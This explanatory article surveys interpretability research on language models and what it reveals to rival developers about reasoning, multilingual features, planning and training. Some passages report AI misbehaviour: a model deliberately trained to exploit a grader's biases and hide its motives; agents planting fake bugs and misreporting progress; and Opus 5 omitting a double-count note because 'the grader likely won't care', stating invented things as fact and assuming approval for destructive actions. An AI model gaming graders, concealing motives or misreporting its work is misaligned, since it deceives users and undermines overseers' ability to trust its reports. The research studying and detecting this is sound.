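The difference between the two results is still unexplained. One possible cause is where the model stores the facts. A model processes text through its layers in order, so it has to find the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. Otherwise it would identify Hay too late to look up her birthplace. Balesni's team tested this by training the first facts into the early layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into later ones, but the model still failed. Training it to represent the middle step internally did not help either. They now suspect that a model learns "Hay" in one form as the answer to a question and needs it in another form to look something up. That wouldn't explain why the model succeeds when one of the facts is real.

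The models also succeeded at least sometimes when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. A rival can therefore run a simple version of the test on any commercial model by putting a dozen invented relationships in the prompt and asking a question that requires two of them. This is easier for the model than recalling both facts from its parameters, so a good score would show only part of what the Dallas graph shows.

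A harder test is possible when a company sells fine-tuning as a service. Balesni's team fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's public interface, without access to its parameters. Their result suggests a risk for a customer, such as a manufacturer, that fine-tunes a model on one document listing which part fits each machine and another listing which warehouse stocks each part. The model may answer questions about either list correctly but fail when asked which warehouse to call about a particular machine. The Haiku study gave no reason to expect this failure, because it tested only facts the model had learned in the ordinary way.

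### Shared concepts in open models

There is less evidence on whether models other than Claude share concepts across languages. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had used its public tools to study multilingual representations in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which it normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". The attribution graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When they set the Spanish features to minus two times their normal value throughout the text, the model continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

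The model kept the topic but lost the language, which suggests that it represents the two separately, as Haiku does. However, Jordan never played for the Celtics, so the intervention may have disturbed more than the language. A single continuation of one prompt can't show how often that happens.

The neurons in Llama's Dallas circuit are another hint of concepts shared across languages. Automatic descriptions label some of them English-specific and others multilingual. In both the "capital" and "state" groups, the neuron labeled English-specific is in an earlier layer than the one labeled multilingual. Similarly, Haiku shared fewer features across languages in its first layers than in its middle ones. But there are only four such neurons in Llama, and some of the descriptions may be wrong.

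The most informative example comes from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which describes how Qwen-3 models prepare for a Spanish noun when they choose between "el" and "la". One prompt describes the sea animal with eight tentacles, so the model should write "el" before "pulpo". The features for the planned word activate on its English equivalent. These features help identify an octopus, but English nouns have no grammatical gender, so the features alone may not be enough for the model to choose the article. The Spanish experiments were less successful than the English ones.

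This and Haiku's tendency to promote English words by default both fit the popular idea that models "think in English", but they are also compatible with a weaker claim. Researchers label a feature by the text that activates it most, so a model trained mostly on English would probably have its most precise concepts labelled by English examples. A feature that looked English might respond almost as strongly to Spanish. To find out, researchers would have to measure its activity on matched text in both languages and then check whether changing it affects the model's output in both.

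*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* cites a 2025 paper by Brinkmann and colleagues on grammatical concepts that models represent in similar ways across very different languages. Grammar is a useful place to look for shared concepts because a shared feature for "plural" can't simply be an English word that the model translates at the end.

If a two-billion-parameter Gemma model already separates a concept from its language, a rival learns little about Haiku's strength from finding that Haiku does so too. Much the same is true of multi-step reasoning. The amount of sharing between languages could still be informative, but the Haiku study compared only two models, too few to show that sharing grows steadily with size. Public transcoders now exist for Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so any laboratory could measure the overlap at five sizes within one family.

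### Whether sharing predicts performance in less common languages

Measuring feature overlap takes only some text and its translation, while a benchmark needs questions, correct answers and usually people who speak the language well enough to check them. If overlap predicted performance, a developer could use it to estimate how well a model handles a language that has no good benchmark.

There are good reasons to doubt that feature overlap between languages would show how well a model uses each one. The Qwen-3 models had features for the right concept on the Spanish prompts, but the experiments on choosing the grammatical article went less well than those in English, so sharing a concept may not be enough for good Spanish. Haiku's shared features are mostly in its middle layers, while the features for producing words in a particular language are near the end. A model could therefore understand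 Basque well but write it badly, and still have high overlap in its middle layers. A transcoder trained mostly on English might also have few features for a rare language. Much of the model's activity on that language would then end up in the error terms, where it can't be counted as features.

None of the studies described here compared overlap with accuracy across many languages. The test would be simple on an open-weight model. Researchers would measure the overlap between English and each of, say, 30 languages, record the model's score on a multilingual benchmark in each, and then try to predict how well it does a new task such as summarising letters:

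score on new task = a + b × benchmark score + c × overlap

The researchers estimate a, b and c from 20 of the languages, then check them on the other ten. If the predictions for those ten are better with the overlap term than without it, overlap provides information that the benchmark doesn't. Until someone does this, a rival that wants to know how well a model handles Swahili should test it in Swahili.

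A rival can also test for knowledge shared between languages without access to the model's internals. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 factual questions correctly in English and 45 of them in Swahili. If its knowledge in the two languages were unrelated, it would answer about 27 correctly in both. If all its Swahili knowledge came from the same store as its English knowledge, it could answer as many as 45 correctly in both. A benchmark that reported only the two totals would not show this difference.

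Easy questions make the comparison uninformative, however, because any model is likely to know the capital of France in both languages, even if it learned the fact twice. The invented facts that Balesni's team used would solve this. A rival could fine-tune a competitor's model on English statements that fictional people keep particular animals, then ask about them in Swahili. If a person keeps an owl, the right answer would be "bundi", which the model could not copy from the English statements. The share of correct answers would directly measure whether the model can learn something in one language and use it in another, as Anthropic suggested Claude can. It would also give a number for each language, which the feature overlap in Haiku did not.

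### What the inside view still adds

The outside tests measure how often a model answers correctly, but not how it reaches the answer. Yang's controls remove questions that the model might have answered from memory, so the score doesn't measure how it handles them. Customers are more likely to ask these ordinary questions, such as the one about Dallas. Haiku's graph for that question showed both the route through Texas and a direct link from Dallas to Austin, neither of which a correct answer alone would have revealed. Balesni and colleagues also point to this combination in Haiku.

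A rival can partly test for the middle step by changing the premise. It could ask, with no written reasoning allowed, for the capital of the state containing Dallas in a world where Dallas is in California. A model that relies entirely on the direct link should still answer Austin, and one that uses the middle step should answer Sacramento. But the prompt now supplies one of the two facts, so a model might follow the altered premise without using the middle step on the normal question. The swap inside Haiku doesn't have this problem because it left the question unchanged.

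Studying a model's internals can also show that it reuses one component for many questions. Arora and colleagues took a single neuron from the Dallas circuit, which according to its description responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, and changed its activity on 50 similar questions. On most of them, this made the model name the state instead of its capital. Correct answers alone would not reveal this reuse, because the model could also produce them from 50 memorised pairs. Knowing about the reuse helps predict the effects of editing or retraining a model, since damage to one shared component could break all 50 answers at once.

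This kind of reuse is easiest to find in a laboratory's own models. Arora's method needs no transcoder, so a developer can apply it to a new model immediately. A developer also has the training data, which an outsider must approximate with public documents. Anthropic could have counted how often Dallas and Austin appear together in Haiku's training data and compared that count with the strength of the direct link in the graph.

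## What circuits show about how a model was trained

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned in two broad stages. Pre-training taught it to predict text, and fine-tuning then taught it to behave as an assistant, which includes refusing harmful requests. A graph of the finished model may show traces of the fine-tuning.

Evidence that a model was fine-tuned is almost useless to a rival, since every commercial assistant is fine-tuned. Evidence of what the developer rewarded would be more useful, because the rival could adopt the same goal or look for its side effects. Evidence of the training method would be the most useful, but it is also the hardest to find, because a developer can teach the same behaviour in several ways.

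### Traces of fine-tuning in Haiku

Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing the two produces a toxic gas, though it will advertise either one alone. To see how refusals work more generally, Lindsey and colleagues drew graphs for 200 varied harmful requests and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and they fall loosely into groups by meaning, so Haiku doesn't seem to have a single mechanism for refusing.

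Some of the features behind these refusals represent a specific danger, such as a software backdoor, and are active mostly on ordinary text like that in pre-training. They activate more general features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically in user-assistant dialogue. Transcoders that the team trained only on pre-training text had very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues take these findings as a hint that the model learned about separate kinds of harm in pre-training, and that fine-tuning then combined them into general "harmful request" features that lead to a refusal.

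This is weaker evidence that fine-tuning created the general features than it looks, because a transcoder learns features only for activity it sees during its own training. If the general features are active mainly in dialogues, a transcoder trained without dialogues will miss them, even if the model had them before fine-tuning. The result is good evidence that refusal is tied to the dialogue format. It is also reasonable to guess that fine-tuning created the general features, since ordinary text contains few assistants turning down requests. Confirming this would require the same analysis of Haiku before fine-tuning, a version outsiders have never had access to.

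The "can't answer" features, which make Haiku decline by default, depend on the same format. They give a small clue about what Anthropic wanted from the model. Predicting text encourages guessing, so Anthropic probably trained Haiku to admit ignorance rather than give a wrong answer. But a rival could learn as much by asking Haiku about twenty people who don't exist. Neither method would show whether Anthropic taught the habit with example answers, rewards for declining, or both.

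### A model trained to please its grader

Developers often fine-tune with a reward model, a program that scores replies and stands in for a human judge. If the reward model has quirks, such as a fondness for long answers, the model in training may learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues built a model with this fault on purpose, and Lindsey and colleagues traced its circuits. They describe the training as follows:

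1. The model read invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which claimed that reward models have certain biases. One was a liking for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.
2. Examples and rewards then taught the model to act on some of the listed biases, but not on others.
3. The model received a penalty for mentioning the biases, so it kept its motives secret when asked.

During fine-tuning, the model became more likely to act on all the listed biases, including those it had never practised, and on new ones that the researchers described in a prompt. It had apparently learned a general tendency to do whatever its grader would score highly.

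Lindsey's team trained a transcoder with 10 million features on pre-training text that included the invented documents but no dialogues. One feature was active almost only in passages that mentioned the study or its biases. When the researchers gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as dialogues, the feature was active in all of them. Without that format, it was active in only one of the same texts, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which makes sense because one of the biases concerns poems. Five other seemingly related features were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and in at most 3% of the plain texts. The model therefore represented its grader's supposed biases whenever it acted as an assistant, whatever the user had asked.

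The team then suppressed these features and watched what happened to four unwanted behaviours.

| Behaviour | Did training teach it directly? | Without intervention | With the bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling the user to call 911, after a list of law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote, after the same list | Yes | 56% | 0% |
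| Best ingredient to put in a soup, in one word | Yes | Chocolate | Vegetables |

*The law-school figures come from 50 sampled replies in each condition.*

This evidence is much stronger than that on Haiku's refusals, because the researchers knew the training recipe and could check the graphs against it. But it doesn't show that anyone could work out an ordinary developer's rewards from a circuit.

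The feature for the biases was readable because the model had been trained on invented documents that named and described each bias, so there was a recognisable concept for the transcoder to find. An ordinary model would simply pick up habits from its reward model's flaws, because its training data doesn't describe them and its developer usually doesn't know about most of them.

In the graph for the chocolate example, the bias features pushed only weakly towards "chocolate". Most of the push came from features that had nothing to do with the biases, such as those for herbs and aromatics, which are active in recipes without any chocolate and yet promote the word directly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had "hardwired" chocolate into anything to do with recipes. A researcher who didn't know about the planted bias could see that it was odd for a herb feature to promote chocolate,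 but not whether a reward had caused it.

A rival could not recover the list of rewarded behaviours from the circuits either. The bias features drove the advice to vote, which training rewarded, but also the advice to call 911 and the verse about the poem, which it never rewarded. Looking for a direct path like the one for chocolate wouldn't reliably separate the rewarded behaviours from the others. Training taught the voting advice directly too, yet suppressing the bias features removed it completely.

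The same confusion could arise in an ordinary model. People write a lot online about chatbots flattering their users, so a new model's training data probably includes such text. If the model learned to associate flattery with the assistant role, a graph might contain a "flattery" feature that is active in every dialogue, even if the developer had never rewarded flattery. Nobody has shown that this happens. The planted model shows that text about assistants can shape how a model behaves as an assistant, at least when fine-tuning encourages it.

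### Comparing two versions of a model

A more direct way to find out what fine-tuning changed is to compare a model's internals before and after it, which researchers call model diffing. Their main tool is the crosscoder, an auxiliary network related to the transcoder. A crosscoder reads the internal activity of two models on the same text and learns one set of features for both. Each feature has separate output weights for each model, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild that model's activity. If one model is the base version, from before fine-tuning, and the other is the finished chat version, the weights indicate which of them uses the feature:

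chat share = size of chat weights ÷ (size of chat weights + size of base weights)

A share near 0.5 means that both models use the feature. A share near 1 suggests that fine-tuning created it, and a share near 0 suggests that fine-tuning removed it.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains why a share of 1 can be misleading. The usual training method penalises large weights, so if a feature contributes something to the base model but more to the chat model, the penalty can push its base weights to zero. A feature that fine-tuning merely strengthened then looks new. A feature can also look new because the crosscoder rebuilds the same activity in the base model from other features. For example, it might learn one "decline politely" feature for the chat model but combine "politeness" and "declining" features to represent the same activity in the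 base model. Even if Anthropic had compared Haiku before and after fine-tuning in this way, it might have overestimated how much of the refusal mechanism was new.

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes tests on ten models, each with a known quirk from narrow fine-tuning. A method succeeded on a model if it found a feature that matched the quirk and changed the model's behaviour when researchers steered with it. The new method succeeded on all ten models, while three older ones succeeded on six, five and four.

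These are among the few measured detection rates in this field, and they show that an older method's failure to find a quirk is weak evidence that none exists. If a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to have a hidden quirk or not, and a method that detects six quirks in ten with no false alarms finds nothing, the researcher's estimate that the model has one should fall only from 50% to 29%. The perfect score is also uncertain, since ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 69%. Planted quirks are also easier to find than the effects of ordinary training, because narrow fine-tuning changes one thing, while a commercial developer changes thousands and nobody has a list of those changes to check findings against.

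A rival would rather compare its own model with someone else's. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared open-weight models from different companies. They say they were the first to use crosscoders for this purpose. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. Ordinary crosscoders favour features both models share, so the researchers reserved some features for each model alone.

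Qwen has features that promote the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and steering with one of them turned censorship on sensitive topics on or off. GPT-OSS has a feature that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. Llama has a feature for American exceptionalism. Boosting it made the model assert that America was superior, but suppressing it had no interpretable effect, so the evidence for this feature is weaker.

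The copyright feature is the clearest clue here to what a developer rewarded, since a model is unlikely to learn a rule against quoting by predicting text. Anyone could have discovered the rule by asking for song lyrics, but the researchers found the feature without having to think of that question, which is the method's main attraction. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the method might have flagged the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o before the update was released.

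The political features are harder to trace to a decision by the developer, because a model could pick up a slant from its pretraining text or during fine-tuning. DeepSeek's model also has a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but DeepSeek built that model on one of Qwen's, so the slant may come from Qwen.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their method on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two models. Reserving features let the crosscoder find more of these 102 than competing methods did, but it usually raised more false alarms too. The researchers think this trade-off is worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. A company trying to work out a competitor's training would have less reason to accept the extra false alarms, since it might waste weeks copying a training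 choice that the competitor never made.

The correct answers aren't known for the real models, so the researchers checked those results separately. They trained a simple linear map to translate activity from one model to the other, steered each model with its version of the feature, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the results were. If a feature belonged only to one model, the translated version should not work in the other. The translated version worked well for many of the features that an ordinary crosscoder had ranked as most exclusive to one model.

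All of these methods need access to the internal activity of both models. Outsiders can compare two open-weight models, or one of their own models with an open-weight model, but they cannot include Haiku. A developer has much better material because it can save copies of a model throughout training and compare them. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track when the model began to recognise that it was being tested.

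### Whether reinforcement learning teaches planning

Unlike the planted model and the crosscoders, planning might offer a clue to the training method. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests at the end that reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises a model's own outputs, puts more pressure on the model to plan.

The argument depends on how pre-training handles mistakes. Suppose the training text reads "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". If the model predicts "a" instead of "an", it gets a small penalty for that one word, and then predicts the next word from the correct "an" in the text. It never has to continue from its own mistake. Under reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from the "a" it wrote, either with "accountant", which is wrong after "a", or with another noun, such as "bookkeeper". If the reward depends on how the sentence turns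 out, training encourages the model to plan the noun before choosing the article.

If this is right, unusually strong planning would suggest that a developer relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Hanna and Ameisen did not test the idea, but they compared base and fine-tuned versions of the Qwen-3 models. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base models were slightly better at choosing "an". The fine-tuned models were much better at choosing "is" when a subtraction leaves one animal, and only they eventually did this reliably. The base models could do the arithmetic, since they gave the right number even after the wrong verb.

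Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to what each training stage covers. The article task resembles ordinary text, while the verb task involves arithmetic, which fine-tuning concentrates on. If reinforcement learning strengthened planning in general, the fine-tuned models should have been better at both tasks. This is only weak evidence against the suggestion, though, because a program that grades maths answers would not penalise "a accountant", so training would encourage planning only where it affects the reward.

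Maar and colleagues found a more consistent advantage for fine-tuned models. These rhymed better than their base versions and generally scored higher on the measures of planning. Steering them towards one of two plausible answers to a question also worked better. The researchers suggest that typical training after pre-training "may boost planning". But all their rhyming measures rise when a model rhymes correctly more often, so a fine-tuned model that had only become better at recognising a request for a couplet would score higher without having learned to plan differently.

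They also found that Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, the two models that respond strongly to steering at the line break, do so in both their base and fine-tuned versions. This planning site must therefore have formed in pre-training. If Haiku is similar, its planning at the line break reveals nothing about how Anthropic fine-tuned it.

Nainani and colleagues studied Python exercises that the fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve. The base model did just as well on the exercises that the fine-tuned model solved by improvising, but it solved only 7 of the 13 that the fine-tuned model solved by planning. The base model also planned, but less effectively, so the researchers conclude that fine-tuning refines planning rather than creating it.

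The comparison favours the fine-tuned model because the researchers kept only exercises it had solved, which guaranteed its score of 13 out of 13. This selection can't fully explain why the base model did worse on the planned exercises, since the researchers chose the improvised exercises the same way and the base model kept up on those. The planned exercises may also have been harder. With only 13 planned exercises, the base model's true success rate on them could be anywhere from about 25% to 81%.

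These comparisons suggest that fine-tuning makes planning more effective on some tasks, probably those it covers. They can't show whether reinforcement learning was responsible, because each compares a base model with a finished one that has been through all of its developer's fine-tuning, which usually combines learning from example answers with learning from rewards.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) approaches the question through theory. It concerns the planning that helps models with long, structured tasks, and it contains no evidence about features that represent a later word in advance. It compares policy gradient, a widely used way of training on rewards, with Q-learning, and finds that Q-learning can reach the best possible training accuracy while preserving the variety of a model's outputs. If this held for commercial models, an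 outsider might learn something about a developer's training method by asking the same question a hundred times and counting the different answers. But many other choices affect variety, including the settings a company uses to run the finished model.

Researchers could test Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion on an open-weight base model by training one copy on correct solutions to a set of problems and rewarding another copy for its own successful attempts at the same problems. Once both copies solved the problems equally often, the researchers would give them the article and verb tasks and count the planning features active before each choice. If the rewarded copy planned more, that would be the first direct support for the suggestion. Training a third copy with a reward that also depended on grammar would test whether training encourages planning only where planning increases the reward.

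A rival would learn little about a model's training even from a positive result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of models with heavy reinforcement learning shape whole lines towards a planned word, and 40% of other models do. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so finding this kind of planning would raise a 50% belief in heavy reinforcement learning to 60%. But a rival would probably start above 50%, since the large developers openly use reinforcement learning. A rival that started at 95% would end at about 97%. The rival would still not know which tasks earned rewards, how the developer scored them or how long the training lasted.

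Separating the effects of different training methods is difficult even when you know which ones were used. Lindsey and colleagues knew that the planted model had learned its chocolate habit from both examples and rewards. They attribute the direct path to the two together, but didn't work out how much each contributed. A rival studying another company's model would have to separate them without knowing that both had been used.

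## Findings about newer models and how fast they go out of date

In October 2025 Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, the successor to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it has released several larger models since. It publishes evidence about how these newer models work internally in research papers and in system cards, which are long documents on each model's safety and capabilities. The papers usually go deeper, but the cards come out on the same day as the model.

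*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the most detailed of the papers, appeared on 6 July 2026. It mostly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model from September 2025. It repeats the key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and uses Opus 4.6 for a few.

### Reading words from the middle of a model

Anthropic's circuit study of 2025 relied on a transcoder with 30 million features, which researchers had to train and then label. The new method, the Jacobian lens, needs no such network. For each token, a language model keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates, and the final state determines the next token. The researchers calculated how a small change to the state at a middle layer would alter the final state, at that token and at all later ones. The answer depends on the prompt, so they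 averaged it over a thousand prompts similar to pre-training text. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer, and the lens is

readout = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the state at the layer, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into a score for every token. The other two operations rescale the numbers and turn the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that this state tends to make the model say, now or later.

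When Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced only the "spider" component of the state with the "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

Gurnee's team calls the part of the model's activity that the lens can describe the J-space. It never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the internal state, so the researchers tested whether the lens misses what matters for the model's answers. For 90 two-step questions, they built representations of the middle step without using the lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that implied the same concept. They then divided each representation into the small part that the lens could express and the remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer as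 intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also held the relevant J-space contents at their normal values, the 28% fell to 6%.

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its lists. Unlike an attribution graph, it shows which concepts are present without showing how they connect. But once a developer has computed the matrices for a model, reading a state takes one matrix multiplication per layer. A developer could probably apply the lens to a new model much sooner than it could train and label a transcoder.

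### What reappeared in the newer models

Gurnee's study also found three of the abilities that Lindsey's team traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One is planning rhymes. In a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night,", the lens already shows "fight" at the start of the second line, which the model writes as "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so this is backward planning. Gurnee and colleagues don't report how often the model plans its rhymes, so a rival can't tell whether planning has become more common since Claude 3.5 Haiku.

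On a set of 50 two-step questions, swapping the unspoken middle step for another moved the answer matching the new step to first place 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are a poor guide to how strong the models are. They measure how often an edit made with the lens takes effect, which depends partly on how well the lens captures each model's concepts. Without any edit, the models usually answer such questions correctly. The difference in rates could also be due to chance. If each prompt provided one trial, the successes would number 27, 35 and 35, and two models with the same underlying rate would differ by eight or more about one time in ten.

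A related experiment tested whether the model uses the same representation for many purposes. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered for China each time. In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. The researchers can't say whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the lens represents them poorly.

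The evidence on languages includes a Chinese prompt that Lindsey's team had also given Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asks for the opposite of "small". In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Sonnet 4.5 therefore still passes through something close to English on this prompt.

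Another experiment shows that this route isn't the only one. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages, one of them in Spanish, and swapped the name of the language in the J-space for another. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the Spanish passage, the swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both cases, but the model relied on it only in the first. A rival that saw the lens output but not the results of the swaps would overestimate how much of the model's Spanish depends on the concept.

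### Limits on unspoken reasoning

The study is more useful to a rival for what it suggests about how much a model can work out before it writes anything. Opus 4.5 correctly answers "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last token of the prompt, the intermediate result 21 ranks first in the lens readout about 71% of the way through the model's layers. The next result, 42, ranks first about eight percentage points later, and 49 does so only in the final layers.

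A competitor could use this to make a prediction. If each further operation takes another eight percentage points of the model's depth and has to wait for the previous one, Opus 4.5 would run out of layers before it computed the fifth result. It should then start to fail on sums with about five operations when it has to answer immediately. The estimate is rough because it comes from one sum, and because a model can work out part of a sum while it is still reading the prompt. But anyone can test it by sending the model sums of increasing length.

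Anthropic gives these positions only as percentages of the model's depth. The paper doesn't give the number of layers, which a rival could use to compare Opus 4.5 with its own models layer by layer.

In experiments by Gurnee's team, thinking about something else also seemed to interfere with the model's multi-step arithmetic, though it could represent two concepts at once while copying a sentence. When the model read long lists of unrelated words in another experiment, only about six of them showed up in the lens at any one point. This doesn't mean that it remembers only six, because attention lets it look back at any earlier token without keeping the whole list active.

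The researchers also tested what Sonnet 4.5 could do without most of its J-space. At each token, they deleted the ten strongest lens concepts across a band of layers, except words the model was about to output, and ran the model on 14 tasks.

| Tasks | Sonnet 4.5 after the strongest deletion |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment, finding an answer in a passage | Close to its normal score |
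| Translation, summaries, analogies, deciphering a simple code, two-step questions | Well below an intact Haiku 4.5 |
| School maths problems | Much less damage when the model writes out its working |

The table points to a limit of benchmarks, not a weakness of Sonnet 4.5, since nobody sells a model in this condition. A model could lose much of its ability to reason silently and keep nearly the same score on a multiple-choice test, so two models with equal scores may differ a good deal in this ability. A rival comparing products would learn more from two-step questions that each model must answer immediately, as in the test that Yang's team built. The result on maths problems also fits GPT-4o's results on that test, where it did far better when it could write down the middle step.

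### What the study gives away about training

Gurnee and colleagues also compared a fine-tuned Claude model with its base version. They gave both a message from a user who had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and was pleased that the pain had gone. Partway through the message, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" on the fine-tuned model, and "pain", "now" and "feels" on the base model. With a normal dose of 1,000 milligrams, the lens on the fine-tuned model showed "safely", "safe" and "maximum".

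Fine-tuning appears to make the model form the assistant's reaction while it is still reading. The base model expressed similar concern once its own turn began, so the difference is in timing. The comparison doesn't show which examples or rewards produced the change, and a rival could run it on its own base and fine-tuned models in an afternoon.

The study also contains a training recipe, which is unusual. The researchers reasoned that if a model thinks silently in terms of things it might say, then teaching it what to say should change how it thinks. They tried this on Haiku 4.5:

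1. Take 10,000 task prompts from Anthropic's production reinforcement-learning environments, have the model begin each task, and stop it at a random turn.
2. Add a question that asks the model to reflect, such as what the most honest thing to do would be.
3. Have the model write an answer while it can see twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out the values the company wants Claude to have.
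4. Remove the principles and fine-tune the model to produce that answer.

The training included no examples of how to behave in the test tasks, and the test prompts did not ask for reflection. In one test, the researchers gave the model 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one, then asked the model for a progress report. On a scale where 1 means presenting the fake as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. In a second test, which used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, the average fell from 0.38 to 0.05. When the researchers deleted the concepts that training had added, the average rose to 0.22 in the first test and 0.23 in the second.

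The recipe is more useful to a rival than the couplet about the soldier, because the rival can try it on its own models. But it is weaker evidence about Claude. Gurnee and colleagues present it as an experiment on one small model and don't know how broadly it works, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic trained any released model this way.

### What system cards report on release day

The system card for Claude Opus 5 came out with the model on 24 July 2026. To examine the model's internal states, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns an internal state into a short description in plain English. It is trained to write descriptions from which the original state can be rebuilt. Anthropic gave this tool to a Claude-based investigator and had it read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning. The investigator looked for places where the internal state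 didn't match the visible reasoning or contained information the model hadn't written down. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

In one example, Opus 5 audits expenses and identifies that two rules apply to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. Its visible reasoning includes a plan to add both charges and note the overlap. The descriptions of its internal state at that point include "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. Its final report gives the double-counted total without the note.

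An accounting firm, or a rival developer that sells to one, could use this immediately by writing 200 expense reports with overlapping rules, running them through Opus 5 and counting the wrong totals. According to the internal description, a possible cause is that the model treats ordinary work as a graded exercise. If that is right, the same carelessness should appear in other jobs where a checker might overlook an error. Readers can learn much less from the example about how Anthropic trained the model, since every large developer trains on tasks with automatic grading.

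The other groups of findings include cases where the model internally represented something as invented while stating it as fact, and cases where it wrongly assumed that a user had approved a destructive action. Anthropic gives no rates for any of them, and rates would show a rival only how common these cases were among transcripts already flagged as concerning. The same document does give figures for its behavioural tests. On a benchmark of factual questions answered from memory, Opus 5 was 11% more accurate than Opus 4.8 but had a 6% higher rate of hallucination. A rival can compare those figures with its own model's score, but it can't do that with a finding such as "the grader likely won't care".

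The descriptions may also be wrong, because methods that produce free text can name concepts that aren't in the model's activity, as Gurnee and colleagues point out when comparing their lens with such tools. The expense case is fairly convincing because the missing note fits the description, but a description with no matching behaviour deserves less trust.

Anthropic's earlier cards have similar sections. The Opus 4.5 card, from late 2025, describes how Anthropic monitored features while the model deceived by omission. In the Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, Anthropic compares the internals of model versions. For the June 2026 card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used the same kind of investigator that it later used for Opus 5. These sections support a safety assessment, so they mostly cover misbehaviour. A rival can learn more from them about a new model's faults than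 about how it plans or combines facts.

### How old each finding was

| Model studied | Model released | Findings published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | July 2026 | 9 months |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | July 2026 | 7 months |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | July 2026 | 5 months |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | July 2026, in its system card | None |

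The Haiku study was further behind than the delay alone suggests. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the lightweight model of its generation, and Anthropic had released the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month before the study came out. When the paper on Sonnet 4.5 appeared, customers could already use Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic describes as its most capable generally available model.

Review accounted for part of the delay in publishing the Sonnet 4.5 report. In their commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of questions to Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in late May and early June, when the report was still changing, partly because of what they asked. A draft therefore existed about eight months after the model's release and at least a month before publication. Outsiders can't tell how much of those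 eight months was research and how much was a choice to wait.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the lag was similar in late 2025, a rival could by early 2026 download a model roughly as capable as the best closed models of the previous September and run its own swaps on it, months before Gurnee's team published anything on Sonnet 4.5. Open models need even less time to match a lightweight model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, which starts out behind the frontier.

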